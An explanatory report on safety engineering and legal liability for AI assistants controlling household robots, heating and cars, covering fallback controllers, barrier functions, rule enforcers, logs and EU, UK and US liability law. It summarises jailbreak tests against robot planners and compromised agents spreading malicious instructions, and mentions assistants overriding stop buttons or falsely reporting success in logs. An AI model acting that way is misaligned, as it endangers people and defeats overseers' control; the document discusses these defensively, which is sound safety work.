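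The complex controller does the work as long as conditions are safe. In a household robot, it might be a neural network that clears the table. A separate monitor watches the robot's speed, load and distance from people. If the robot gets too close to a person, the monitor gives control to the simple controller, which can only slow down, stop and hold the load. The simple controller only has to keep the robot safe, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that it doesn't need to know how to clear a table. Engineers can check this small program thoroughly, which nobody can yet do for a large neural network.

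The monitor has to act early enough. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second every second needs this distance to stop:

10² / (2 × 8) = 6.25 metres

A monitor that switches to the simple controller only when an obstacle is 5 metres away switches too late, however good that controller is. The monitor also needs extra distance to cover its own delay.

Simplex suits the robot better than the car, because a slow robot can usually stop where it is. A car on a motorway has to find a gap, change lanes and park, so the controller that takes over can't be very simple.

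The two controllers may also share a weakness. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that engineers must examine shared sensors, power, processors and communication before treating the fallback as independent. If the only camera misses a child, neither controller will stop. A second copy of the same neural network doesn't help either. *GURU* notes that in nuclear plants, the main concern about shared failures is software faults common to every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

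A safe movement can still serve the wrong purpose. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), earlier safety filters for cars mostly check that the car avoids collisions and stays on drivable road. A car that an assistant has sent to the wrong town can pass all these checks.

### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the complex controller entirely, whereas a control barrier function can change a command just enough to keep the machine in a safe region. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory. According to *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a common application is cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.

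The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive when the machine is safely inside the region, zero at the edge and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h gets smaller, it must fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A machine that starts inside the region and always obeys the inequality therefore stays inside.

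Consider a robot moving in a straight line towards a person who is standing still. Let d be the distance left before the robot has to be stationary, v its speed and b its strongest braking. Its stopping distance is v² / (2b), so a suitable choice is

h = d − v² / (2b)

If a is the commanded acceleration, with negative values for braking, h changes at a rate of −v − va/b. Putting this into the inequality gives the highest acceleration that the filter allows:

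a ≤ b × (αh/v − 1)

Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second every second, and α is 1 per second. The complex controller commands it to speed up by 0.3 metres per second every second.

| Distance left at this speed | h | Highest acceleration allowed | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 1.5 | 0.5 | Passes the command unchanged |
| 1 metre | 0.5 | −0.5 | Replaces it with moderate braking |
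| 0.5 metres | 0 | −1 | Replaces it with full braking |

The filter does not depend on why the controller issued a command to speed up, so it works equally well against a hidden instruction, a software fault and a misheard word. The calculation is also short enough for a local controller to repeat many times a second.

The guarantee holds only if the numbers in the formula are right. On a wet floor, the robot might brake at 0.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². It would then need a metre to stop from this speed, but the filter would order full braking with only half a metre left. The formula also leaves out the distance a person covers while walking towards the robot. Engineers can allow for both by assuming weak brakes and an approaching person, though the robot will then be slower. A stopping-distance formula doesn't cover other hazards, such as a knife the robot is carrying.

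### RoboGuard and other systems that enforce rules

Hazards that depend on the meaning of a scene need a different kind of check. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which lets a designer write rules in ordinary language. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. A language model applies the rules to the robot's current map and writes the results in a formal notation. For example, a result might forbid the robot to drive to where a person is standing. This model never receives the user's words, so a jailbreak in the request cannot reach it directly. Conventional software then compares the robot's plan with the formal rules and replaces any plan that breaks them.

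The researchers used jailbreaks to request seven kinds of harm, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone. Without RoboGuard, the strongest of these attacks produced an unsafe plan 92.3% of the time. With RoboGuard, the rate was 2.3%, rising to 5.2% when the attacker could also examine its internal workings and design new attacks against it. RoboGuard didn't block any of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests.

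In one of the real trials, the robot was asked to find a person and run into them. Its map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard let it explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a new rule that kept it away from them. If the robot had failed to detect the person, there would have been no such rule, and Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate map among the system's limits. They add that larger environments give the model more to reason about, and that this formal notation may be unsuitable where momentum matters.

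The conventional software guarantees that a plan follows the formal rules, but those rules can still be wrong. Some failures occurred because the model didn't recognise that a hammer can also be a weapon. RoboGuard mainly screens plans before the robot carries them out, and *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover recovery after something goes wrong. A robot that has already spilled hot oil needs a safe way to continue, and rejecting the original plan no longer helps.

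The safety of newer systems depends heavily on their rules. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turned written laboratory rules into checks on a simulated robot, such as blocking a pour that would mix two incompatible chemicals. When an untrained model translated the rules, unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of runs. The full system, with a trained translator, reduced this to 23.8% but intervened wrongly in 6.2%. The tests used rules from sources that the translator had not trained on, as would happen when the owner of a household robot adds a rule.

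*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested safety rules for simulated household robots. Rules written by experts caught only 17 of 52 unsafe runs. Software then revised the rules using runs that people had labelled safe or unsafe, for example by adding a condition about carrying liquids. The revised rules caught 49 of the 52 and raised four false alarms among 48 safe runs. The 52 are all the unsafe runs in the dataset, so the software had probably learned from some of the runs used to test the rules, which would inflate the result. Even so, the expert rules' low detection rate supports the argument in *HomeGuard* (2026) that nobody can list by hand every dangerous combination of objects in a cluttered home.

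A rule about physical safety also does not prevent theft, because a robot can carry a television out to a burglar's van without endangering anyone. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) therefore checks separately whether an action is safe and whether it belongs to a task that an authorised person gave the robot.

### Language models in building climate systems

Offices and other large buildings are a useful comparison, because a mistake there can shut down a boiler or emergency ventilation. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies published between 2023 and March 2026 and sorts them by how much responsibility the model has. In some, a person acts on the model's advice or reviews its output. In others, the model acts by itself on low-risk matters, such as keeping temperatures comfortable. At the highest level, it would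 issue commands that directly affect safety, with no human oversight.

None of the studies used a language model at the highest level, and only four let one act alone on low-risk matters. The reviewers judged no system ready for industry, three nearly ready and 63 suitable only for research. One of the three nearly ready systems adjusted the climate in a real office over two periods totaling about seven and a half weeks, with reported energy savings of 47.9%.

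This restraint is limited evidence of danger, because nearly half of the studies concerned computer models of a building's energy use, not physical equipment. Companies may also have tried riskier uses without publishing them. Still, Neubauer and colleagues found that the prototypes lacked the protections that a more independent role would require, including fixed fallback controllers and separate sensors to detect problems.

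For any near-term role, they recommend physical limits outside the language model and a fallback controller or manual override that works without it. They also want people to review outputs that affect safety, the system to log its inputs and outputs, and engineers to test it on data from real buildings. There has been less caution in homes, where Gemini can already turn on a heater for a family that has no engineer to call.

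### Stop buttons, manual operation and logs

A person must be able to stop a machine without the assistant, the hub or the internet. For a robot, this means a large button on its body that sends a signal straight to the local controller, which puts the robot in its safe state. Someone the robot has pinned against a wall needs to be able to reach a button, so one on the back is not enough. A spoken "stop" is a useful addition if a small program inside the robot recognises the word, because waiting several seconds for a language model would be too slow.

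Releasing the stop button should not restart the robot. A person should have to check the area and then restart the robot, and the assistant should have no command for restarting it. Otherwise, the assistant could override the stop to finish its task.

Manual controls keep the household running when the assistant is off. The oven needs a knob that overrides any remote setting, the lock needs a key and an inside handle, and the car needs a brake pedal that always works. Families rarely use some of these controls, so they should try them a few times a year with the hub unplugged.

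Logs help people work out afterwards what happened. A useful entry includes the request, the person or program it came from, the permission used, the command sent and the device's state afterwards. The assistant should not be able to edit the log, since a model that falsely reports success could put the same false report there. HearthNet gave logging to a separate agent that could not control any device, and that agent recorded all 153 events in the tests. Google has announced a history for Android that covers one day of AI assistants' activity, including the apps each one used. One day would be too short for a family that returns from a two-week holiday to find a window open.

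### Staged trials

A household can give a new assistant more authority in stages. For the first few weeks, it could be limited to proposing commands while the residents note which ones they would reject. It could then control lights and curtains, then the heating within a narrow range, and later the oven while an adult is in the kitchen. The household would add the lock and the car last, if at all.

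The number of successful trials needed is larger than most people expect. If an assistant makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could, with 95% confidence, still be as high as about

3 / n

After 300 faultless commands to a lock, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 faultless commands. A family that locks its door four times a day would need more than 20 years to reach that number, but a manufacturer with 10,000 test homes could reach it in a day. Most of those commands would be ordinary, so the manufacturer would still have to create power cuts, jammed bolts and hostile messages on purpose. A new version of the language model can behave differently, so after an update to the assistant, the riskiest actions should return to an earlier stage.

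### One central assistant or several narrow ones

A household could instead use one assistant for email and appointments, another for the house and a third for the car. This reduces the number of ways that hostile text can reach a machine. One assistant with five untrusted inputs and eight physical tools has 40 such paths. Suppose the office assistant takes the email, calendar and web pages but controls no machines. The house assistant takes camera images and sound and has six tools, and the car assistant takes only sound and has two:

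3 × 0 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 14 paths

The reduction disappears if the assistants freely pass text to each other. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others or left the instructions in shared memory. CaMeL's strict separation of instructions from data is one defence. Another is to let the assistants exchange only structured messages with fixed fields, such as "arrival time: 18:00".

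| | One central assistant | Several separate assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Can notice dangerous combinations, but one stolen account or fooled model reaches every machine | A break-in reaches fewer machines, but nobody may notice that the car is running in a closed garage |
| Convenience | One request can prepare the whole house | The resident has to make several requests and remember which assistant does what |
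| Cost | One subscription and one setup, but a single outage affects everything | More subscriptions, updates and passwords, and possibly more hardware |

Zhan and colleagues argue that a few specialised agents are easier to audit and restart than one large agent. But their system ran on three small computers and a phone, and few families would accept that much equipment for simple tasks such as dimming the lights. Each agent that handled a request also typically added one to five seconds of delay.

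The best arrangement for most households is probably one assistant that talks to people and makes plans, with separate controllers that decide whether to carry out each command. The assistant could read from many sources, while the controllers for the lock, the robot and the car would each apply their own limits and accept only structured commands. This costs little more than a single central assistant, because the controllers can be ordinary software without their own language models.

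The car is the strongest candidate for staying outside the system because it can do the most damage and running the house requires very little from it. An engine-status reading and a sensor in the garage would cover the worst hazard without giving the assistant any control over the car.

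## Who is answerable when harm occurs

Permissions and stop buttons make injuries rarer, but some people will still get hurt. If one company made both the machine and its software, an injured person knows which company to complain to. But an assistant, a hub and a robot may come from three companies, and each can blame the other two.

### A broken wrist and three companies

Suppose Nadia has her friend Tom over for dinner and afterwards tells her AI assistant, "Clear the table." The assistant, made by one company, sends a command through a second company's hub to a third company's robot, telling it to carry a tray of dishes to the kitchen. The command is valid because it has the right format, comes from an authorised account and stays within the robot's limits on weight and speed. But Tom is kneeling behind the robot to plug in his phone. The robot backs away from the table, knocks him over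 and breaks his wrist.

| Party | What they controlled | What they knew | What could have prevented the injury | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant company | The plan and the command | A camera image from five seconds earlier showed Tom on the floor, but the software used it only to count dishes | Waiting until he had moved | The image and the plan |
| Hub company | Permissions and delivery | Two people were in the room | Requiring a clear path before any robot carries a load | The permission settings and the time of delivery |
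| Robot maker | Sensors, movement and speed | The rear sensor misses anything lower than 50 centimetres, and three owners had reported collisions with pets | A lower sensor, or never reversing without a clear view | Test results, complaints and the sensor log |
| Nadia | The request and the stop button | The manual warned people to keep two metres away, but she had not read it | Checking behind the robot | The request and the time she pressed stop |
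| Tom | Where he knelt | A robot was in the room | Kneeling somewhere else | His own account and the image |

Nothing broke, and each company could truthfully report that its product worked as designed. The robot maker has the weakest defence, because a lower sensor would have protected Tom no matter who sent the command, and complaints had already revealed the blind spot. The assistant company has the next weakest defence, and it might deserve most of the blame if it had ignored a warning from the robot maker about the blind spot.

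*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds the same problem throughout the AI industry, where no single company controls the whole supply chain. Users know best how they will use a system but may not know about weaknesses that arose earlier in the chain. Nadia, for example, knows her dining room but not the height of the robot's sensor.

### Blame, payment and explanation

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and legal liability concerns who must pay compensation or face a penalty. A duty to explain requires someone to give a truthful account of what happened and produce the records. These three can fall on different parties. The robot maker might have to pay Tom even if its engineers had been careful. The hub company might deserve no blame and owe nothing, but it should still hand over its log, because only that log shows when the command passed through the hub.

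A company that expects to pay compensation for an accident has a reason to explain as little as possible about it. Aviation partly avoids this problem because safety investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and courts handle compensation separately. Household accidents are rarely investigated this way, so the explanation usually depends on what information the injured person can get from the companies.

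### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap". On his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. A machine that keeps learning may come to behave in ways its maker did not program and its owner cannot foresee. If it then injures someone, neither of them had enough control to deserve the blame, and blaming the machine makes no sense, so nobody is responsible.

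One reply is that the maker chose to sell a machine whose behaviour it could not predict. It may not have foreseen this particular accident, but it could foresee that there would be accidents. That general knowledge is probably enough for blame if the maker skipped obvious tests. Matthias's argument is stronger if the maker tested thoroughly and the remaining risk was tiny. The law can still require the maker to compensate victims, but this does not necessarily mean that anyone is to blame.

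Tom's injury doesn't fit Matthias's argument well, because all of it was predictable. Responsibility is hard to assign here because several parties each contributed a little. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever controls a layer of an AI system should be liable for failures in that layer, even if a contract names someone else as the system's owner. This would have worked well if the hub had changed the command on its way to the robot, but it works less well here because the harm came from a combination of layers that each worked as designed.

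*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from American law on cleaning up polluted land. Each company that contributed to the harm would be liable for its share unless it could show otherwise. Tom would not have to reconstruct how three companies' software worked together, although a court would still have to decide each company's share.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the wrong person would be blamed. She used the term "moral crumple zone" because, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and its maker. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which operators faced confusing automated systems.

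Nadia could easily end up in this position. Suppose the assistant had asked, "Clear the table now?" and she had tapped "yes". The companies could then present the accident as the result of her decision, although the question contained nothing about Tom or the blind spot. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, which makes it less effective when users lack practical control.

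But the nearest human is sometimes at fault. If Nadia had seen Tom behind the robot and given the order anyway, she would deserve much of the blame. Drivers would also have less reason to watch the road if they were never held responsible. Elish's idea is a reason to check how much control a person had, including what they could see, what they could change and how long they had, but it doesn't prove the person innocent. If the robot started half a metre from Tom and reversed at half a metre per second, Nadia had one second to stop it.

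### The EU's new product liability rules

Tom's best claim in much of Europe would soon come under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, a date settled by a correction in May 2026. A robot sold earlier generally stays under the 1985 rules, though a later software update that substantially changes its risks could bring it under the new ones.

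The Directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The maker of a robot that accepts outside commands should expect some of them to arrive when a person is in the way, so it can't defend itself just by showing that the command came from another company's assistant.

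Whether the robot maker is also liable for a defect in the assistant depends on how the two were connected. The explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the same law in its final text before signature, give a voice assistant that controls other products as an example of a "related service". Such a service counts as a component of the robot if the robot maker authorised the connection or presented the assistant as part of its product. Making a connection technically possible, or recommending certain brands, is not enough. A robot maker that includes the assistant in its own package would probably be liable for the assistant's defects, while one that only supports MCP probably would not. Either way, Tom could claim against the assistant company directly if its software was defective.

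Tom would still have to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once he presents a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he need only show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. He doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

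If two or more companies are liable, Tom can recover the full amount from one of them, and that company can pursue the others. A mistake by Nadia doesn't reduce what the companies owe him, but his own carelessness might. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Companies may try this defence for AI behaviour that no test revealed, but it won't work for a blind spot that owners have already complained about. Finland doesn't allow the defence at all, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

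The Directive exempts free software developed outside any business. If Nadia ran volunteer-made hub software on her own computer, Tom could not use the Directive against the volunteers. A company that built the same software into a hub and sold it could be liable for defects in the software.

The 27 member states had until 9 December to write the Directive into national law, and many were late. Reed Smith counted only three that had finished by late summer. Germany followed in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In late November, Austria and Bulgaria still had only drafts (Wolf Theiss, *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026). A directive does not normally give one private party rights against another until national law adopts it, so Tom's legal position could depend for a while on where he was injured.

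The Directive doesn't replace ordinary claims for carelessness, which Tom could bring against Nadia as well as the companies. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2022 to make such claims easier in AI cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. However, the AI Act regulates companies' conduct and does not provide compensation for someone like Tom.

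### Safety laws and their dates

Three other EU laws set safety requirements for connected products. If a product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm Tom suffered, a court must presume that the product is defective.

| Law | What it adds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security requirements for connected products, and reports of attacks and exploited flaws | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
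| Machinery Regulation | Safety requirements for machines, including protection against tampering | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Risk management, human oversight and automatic logs | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI inside regulated products | Similar duties, combined with the checks for each type of product | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

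Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, the Cyber Resilience Act gives it 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). These deadlines would matter in a hack that reached many homes, but not in Tom's case, because nobody attacked the robot. The Act does not cover most cars, which have their own security rules.

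The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, requires some machines that change their own behaviour to keep data on their safety decisions for a year. But it excludes many household electrical appliances, so a robot maker first has to work out whether its product counts as a machine or an appliance.

The AI Act's later dates come from an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An ordinary household assistant would probably not be a stand-alone high-risk system. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure among its examples of that category. Machinery is a special case under the amendment, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), so the 2028 date may not apply to every robot.

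### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, but much of it still needs detailed regulations. In 2025 the government was aiming to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. The Act makes a company responsible for how an authorised self-driving car drives. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is in control, which protects them from becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. They must still take over when the system issues a proper request.

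An earlier Act, from 2018, governs compensation for a crash. The insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Neither Act covers Tom's accident, because the robot isn't a road vehicle. He would have to rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which does not expressly mention software, or prove that somebody was careless.

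In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. A manufacturer can generally be liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness, but a claim about a bad design often depends on whether a safer design was practical. Tom could point to a lower sensor as the safer design. Companies often respond that someone else altered the product, and a robot maker might say this if its robot was connected to another company's assistant. This argument doesn't always succeed. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over the explosion of a modified Mustang.

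AI agents are a newer problem for American courts. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) says there is no established doctrine for failures of autonomous agents, but it describes two ways to hold their developers liable, through ordinary product liability or by taking away profits that a company made unjustly at others' expense. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a California case against the OpenAI Foundation is testing how existing law applies to a company whose models and agents break the rules.

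### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on shared control between a person and a car's software concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

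In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, leaving 67% to McGee. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's compensatory damages were $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. These sums were its share of the losses, so the total was about

($19.5 million + $23.1 million) / 0.33 ≈ $129 million

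Although the jury assigned Tesla a minority of the fault, it judged the company's conduct severely. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate victims, bringing the total Tesla owed to about $243 million. According to Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury instructions described gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it showed conscious disregard for people's lives or safety.

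The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Business groups object that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). But a rule that required only standard features would protect every carmaker if all of them lacked a useful one.

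Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the judgment. If it does not, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The appeal was pending in the summer, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

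The case shows that a manufacturer can be liable even when the driver was careless. It applies less well to Tom's accident because Tesla made the car, the driver-assistance system and the warnings, so the jury did not have to compare several companies. McGee was also in the driver's seat, with controls in front of him and a legal duty to watch the road, whereas Nadia gave a general instruction and was not steering anything.

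Sharing out fault can also affect whether the injured person gets all the money. Suppose Tom's losses are €60,000, and a court puts 45% of the fault on the robot maker, 30% on the assistant company, 10% on the hub company and 15% on Nadia. If each pays only its own share, as Tesla did with the compensatory damages, and the assistant company is bankrupt, Tom loses

0.30 × €60,000 = €18,000

Under the EU Directive, if the robot maker is liable, Tom can recover the full €60,000 from it. The robot maker then bears the risk that the assistant company can't pay. This is harsh on a company with a minor share of the fault, but the robot maker is better placed than Tom to choose reliable partners and insure against their failure.

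### What an incident record should contain

A court can divide responsibility sensibly only if it can establish what happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harm from AI can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because several parties share responsibility. A useful record of Tom's accident would contain seven kinds of entry:

| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
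|---|---|---|
| Request | 20:14:02, Nadia: "Clear the table" | What she asked for |
| Data read | 20:14:03, camera image with a person on the floor | What the assistant could have taken into account |
| Model version | Versions of the assistant's model and the robot's software | Whether an update changed the behaviour |
| Permission | One tray, valid for two minutes, no confirmation required | Who allowed the action, and on what terms |
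| Command | 20:14:08, number 4471, carry tray to kitchen | What the assistant sent, and whether the hub altered it |
| Device response | 20:14:10, starts reversing; 20:14:11, contact | What the robot did, and what its sensors missed |
| Human override | 20:14:12, stop button pressed | Whether anyone had time to intervene |

The three companies should also log the command under the same number and synchronize their clocks, so that their records can be matched. If the hub's clock were six seconds slow, the hub would record the command at 20:14:02, one second before the camera image. The assistant company could then wrongly appear to have had no picture of Tom when it sent the command.

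*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes using such records to score each party from 0 to 1 on each aspect of its responsibility for a harmful event, with weights for how much each aspect matters. With four parties and three aspects, Tom's accident would need 12 scores. The method requires people to state their assumptions, but somebody still has to choose the weights. Without full records, it can identify the parties involved but can't show how much each contributed to the injury.

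The Directive's disclosure rule could reward companies for recording less. A company that refuses to hand over a log faces a presumption that its product was defective, but a company that never kept one has nothing to hand over. The presumption also applies if the law required the product to keep a log and it could not. The delay to the AI Act's logging duties therefore postpones one reason to keep good records.

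Good records are also intrusive. A year of text entries would take up only about 146 megabytes, assuming 2 kilobytes per command and 200 commands a day, but they would show when Nadia gets home, who visits and what people say in her dining room. Tom may not have agreed to any of this. Keeping everything would protect guests who are injured, but it would also mean monitoring all the others.

A reasonable compromise is for the hub to store the text entries in the house for a few weeks, and for the robot and cameras to keep only the last minute of images. After a collision, a press of the stop button or a report of an injury, the system would save the images and entries from around that time. It should save the images themselves, because a written description would repeat any mistake the software had made about the scene.

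Saved records need to last much longer than ordinary ones. Under the Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and the company responsible. If a system deletes everything after 30 days, Tom could lose his evidence before he finds a lawyer. He should be able to get a copy without Nadia's permission, and neither she nor the companies should be able to delete the original while a claim is possible. Deleting ordinary entries protects everyone's privacy, but some injuries will go unnoticed until those entries are gone.

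### Insurance and contract terms

Companies often use warnings and terms of service to pass risk to their customers. Google, for example, warns that its household controls are "for convenience only." Under the new Directive, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Tom never accepted any company's terms, and the Directive does not let a contract limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

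Contract terms matter more when the loss is only financial. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent, and explains that the Directive does not cover financial loss alone. If an assistant wrongly turns off Nadia's heating and a frozen pipe floods the floor, she may be able to claim for the damage under the Directive. If it heats an empty house for a week, she has to rely on her contract or other consumer law to recover the cost. The Directive does not cover a privacy breach alone either.

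The companies can still divide the cost among themselves. The robot maker might require the assistant company to repay it for any accident that a bad command causes. Such an agreement cannot reduce what Tom receives, and it gives the robot maker little protection if the assistant company is small and uninsured. Reed Smith advises businesses to agree on who is responsible for safety updates and to check that their insurance covers software, lost data and psychological injury.

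Nadia's home insurance may cover her if Tom claims she was careless, but she should check its terms on robots, cyberattacks and cars. A policy that excludes cyberattacks could lead to a dispute about whether a bad command came from an intruder or an ordinary fault. The incident record could settle this, so she should save it before she resets the hub or sends the robot for repair.

The British rule for self-driving cars would be a good model for household robots. One insurer would pay Tom promptly, then work out with the three companies how much each should contribute. The insurer is much better equipped to do this than Tom is. The price of the robot or a household policy would include the cost of this cover. If insurers charged more for robots with blind spots, makers would also have a reason to fix the blind spots.
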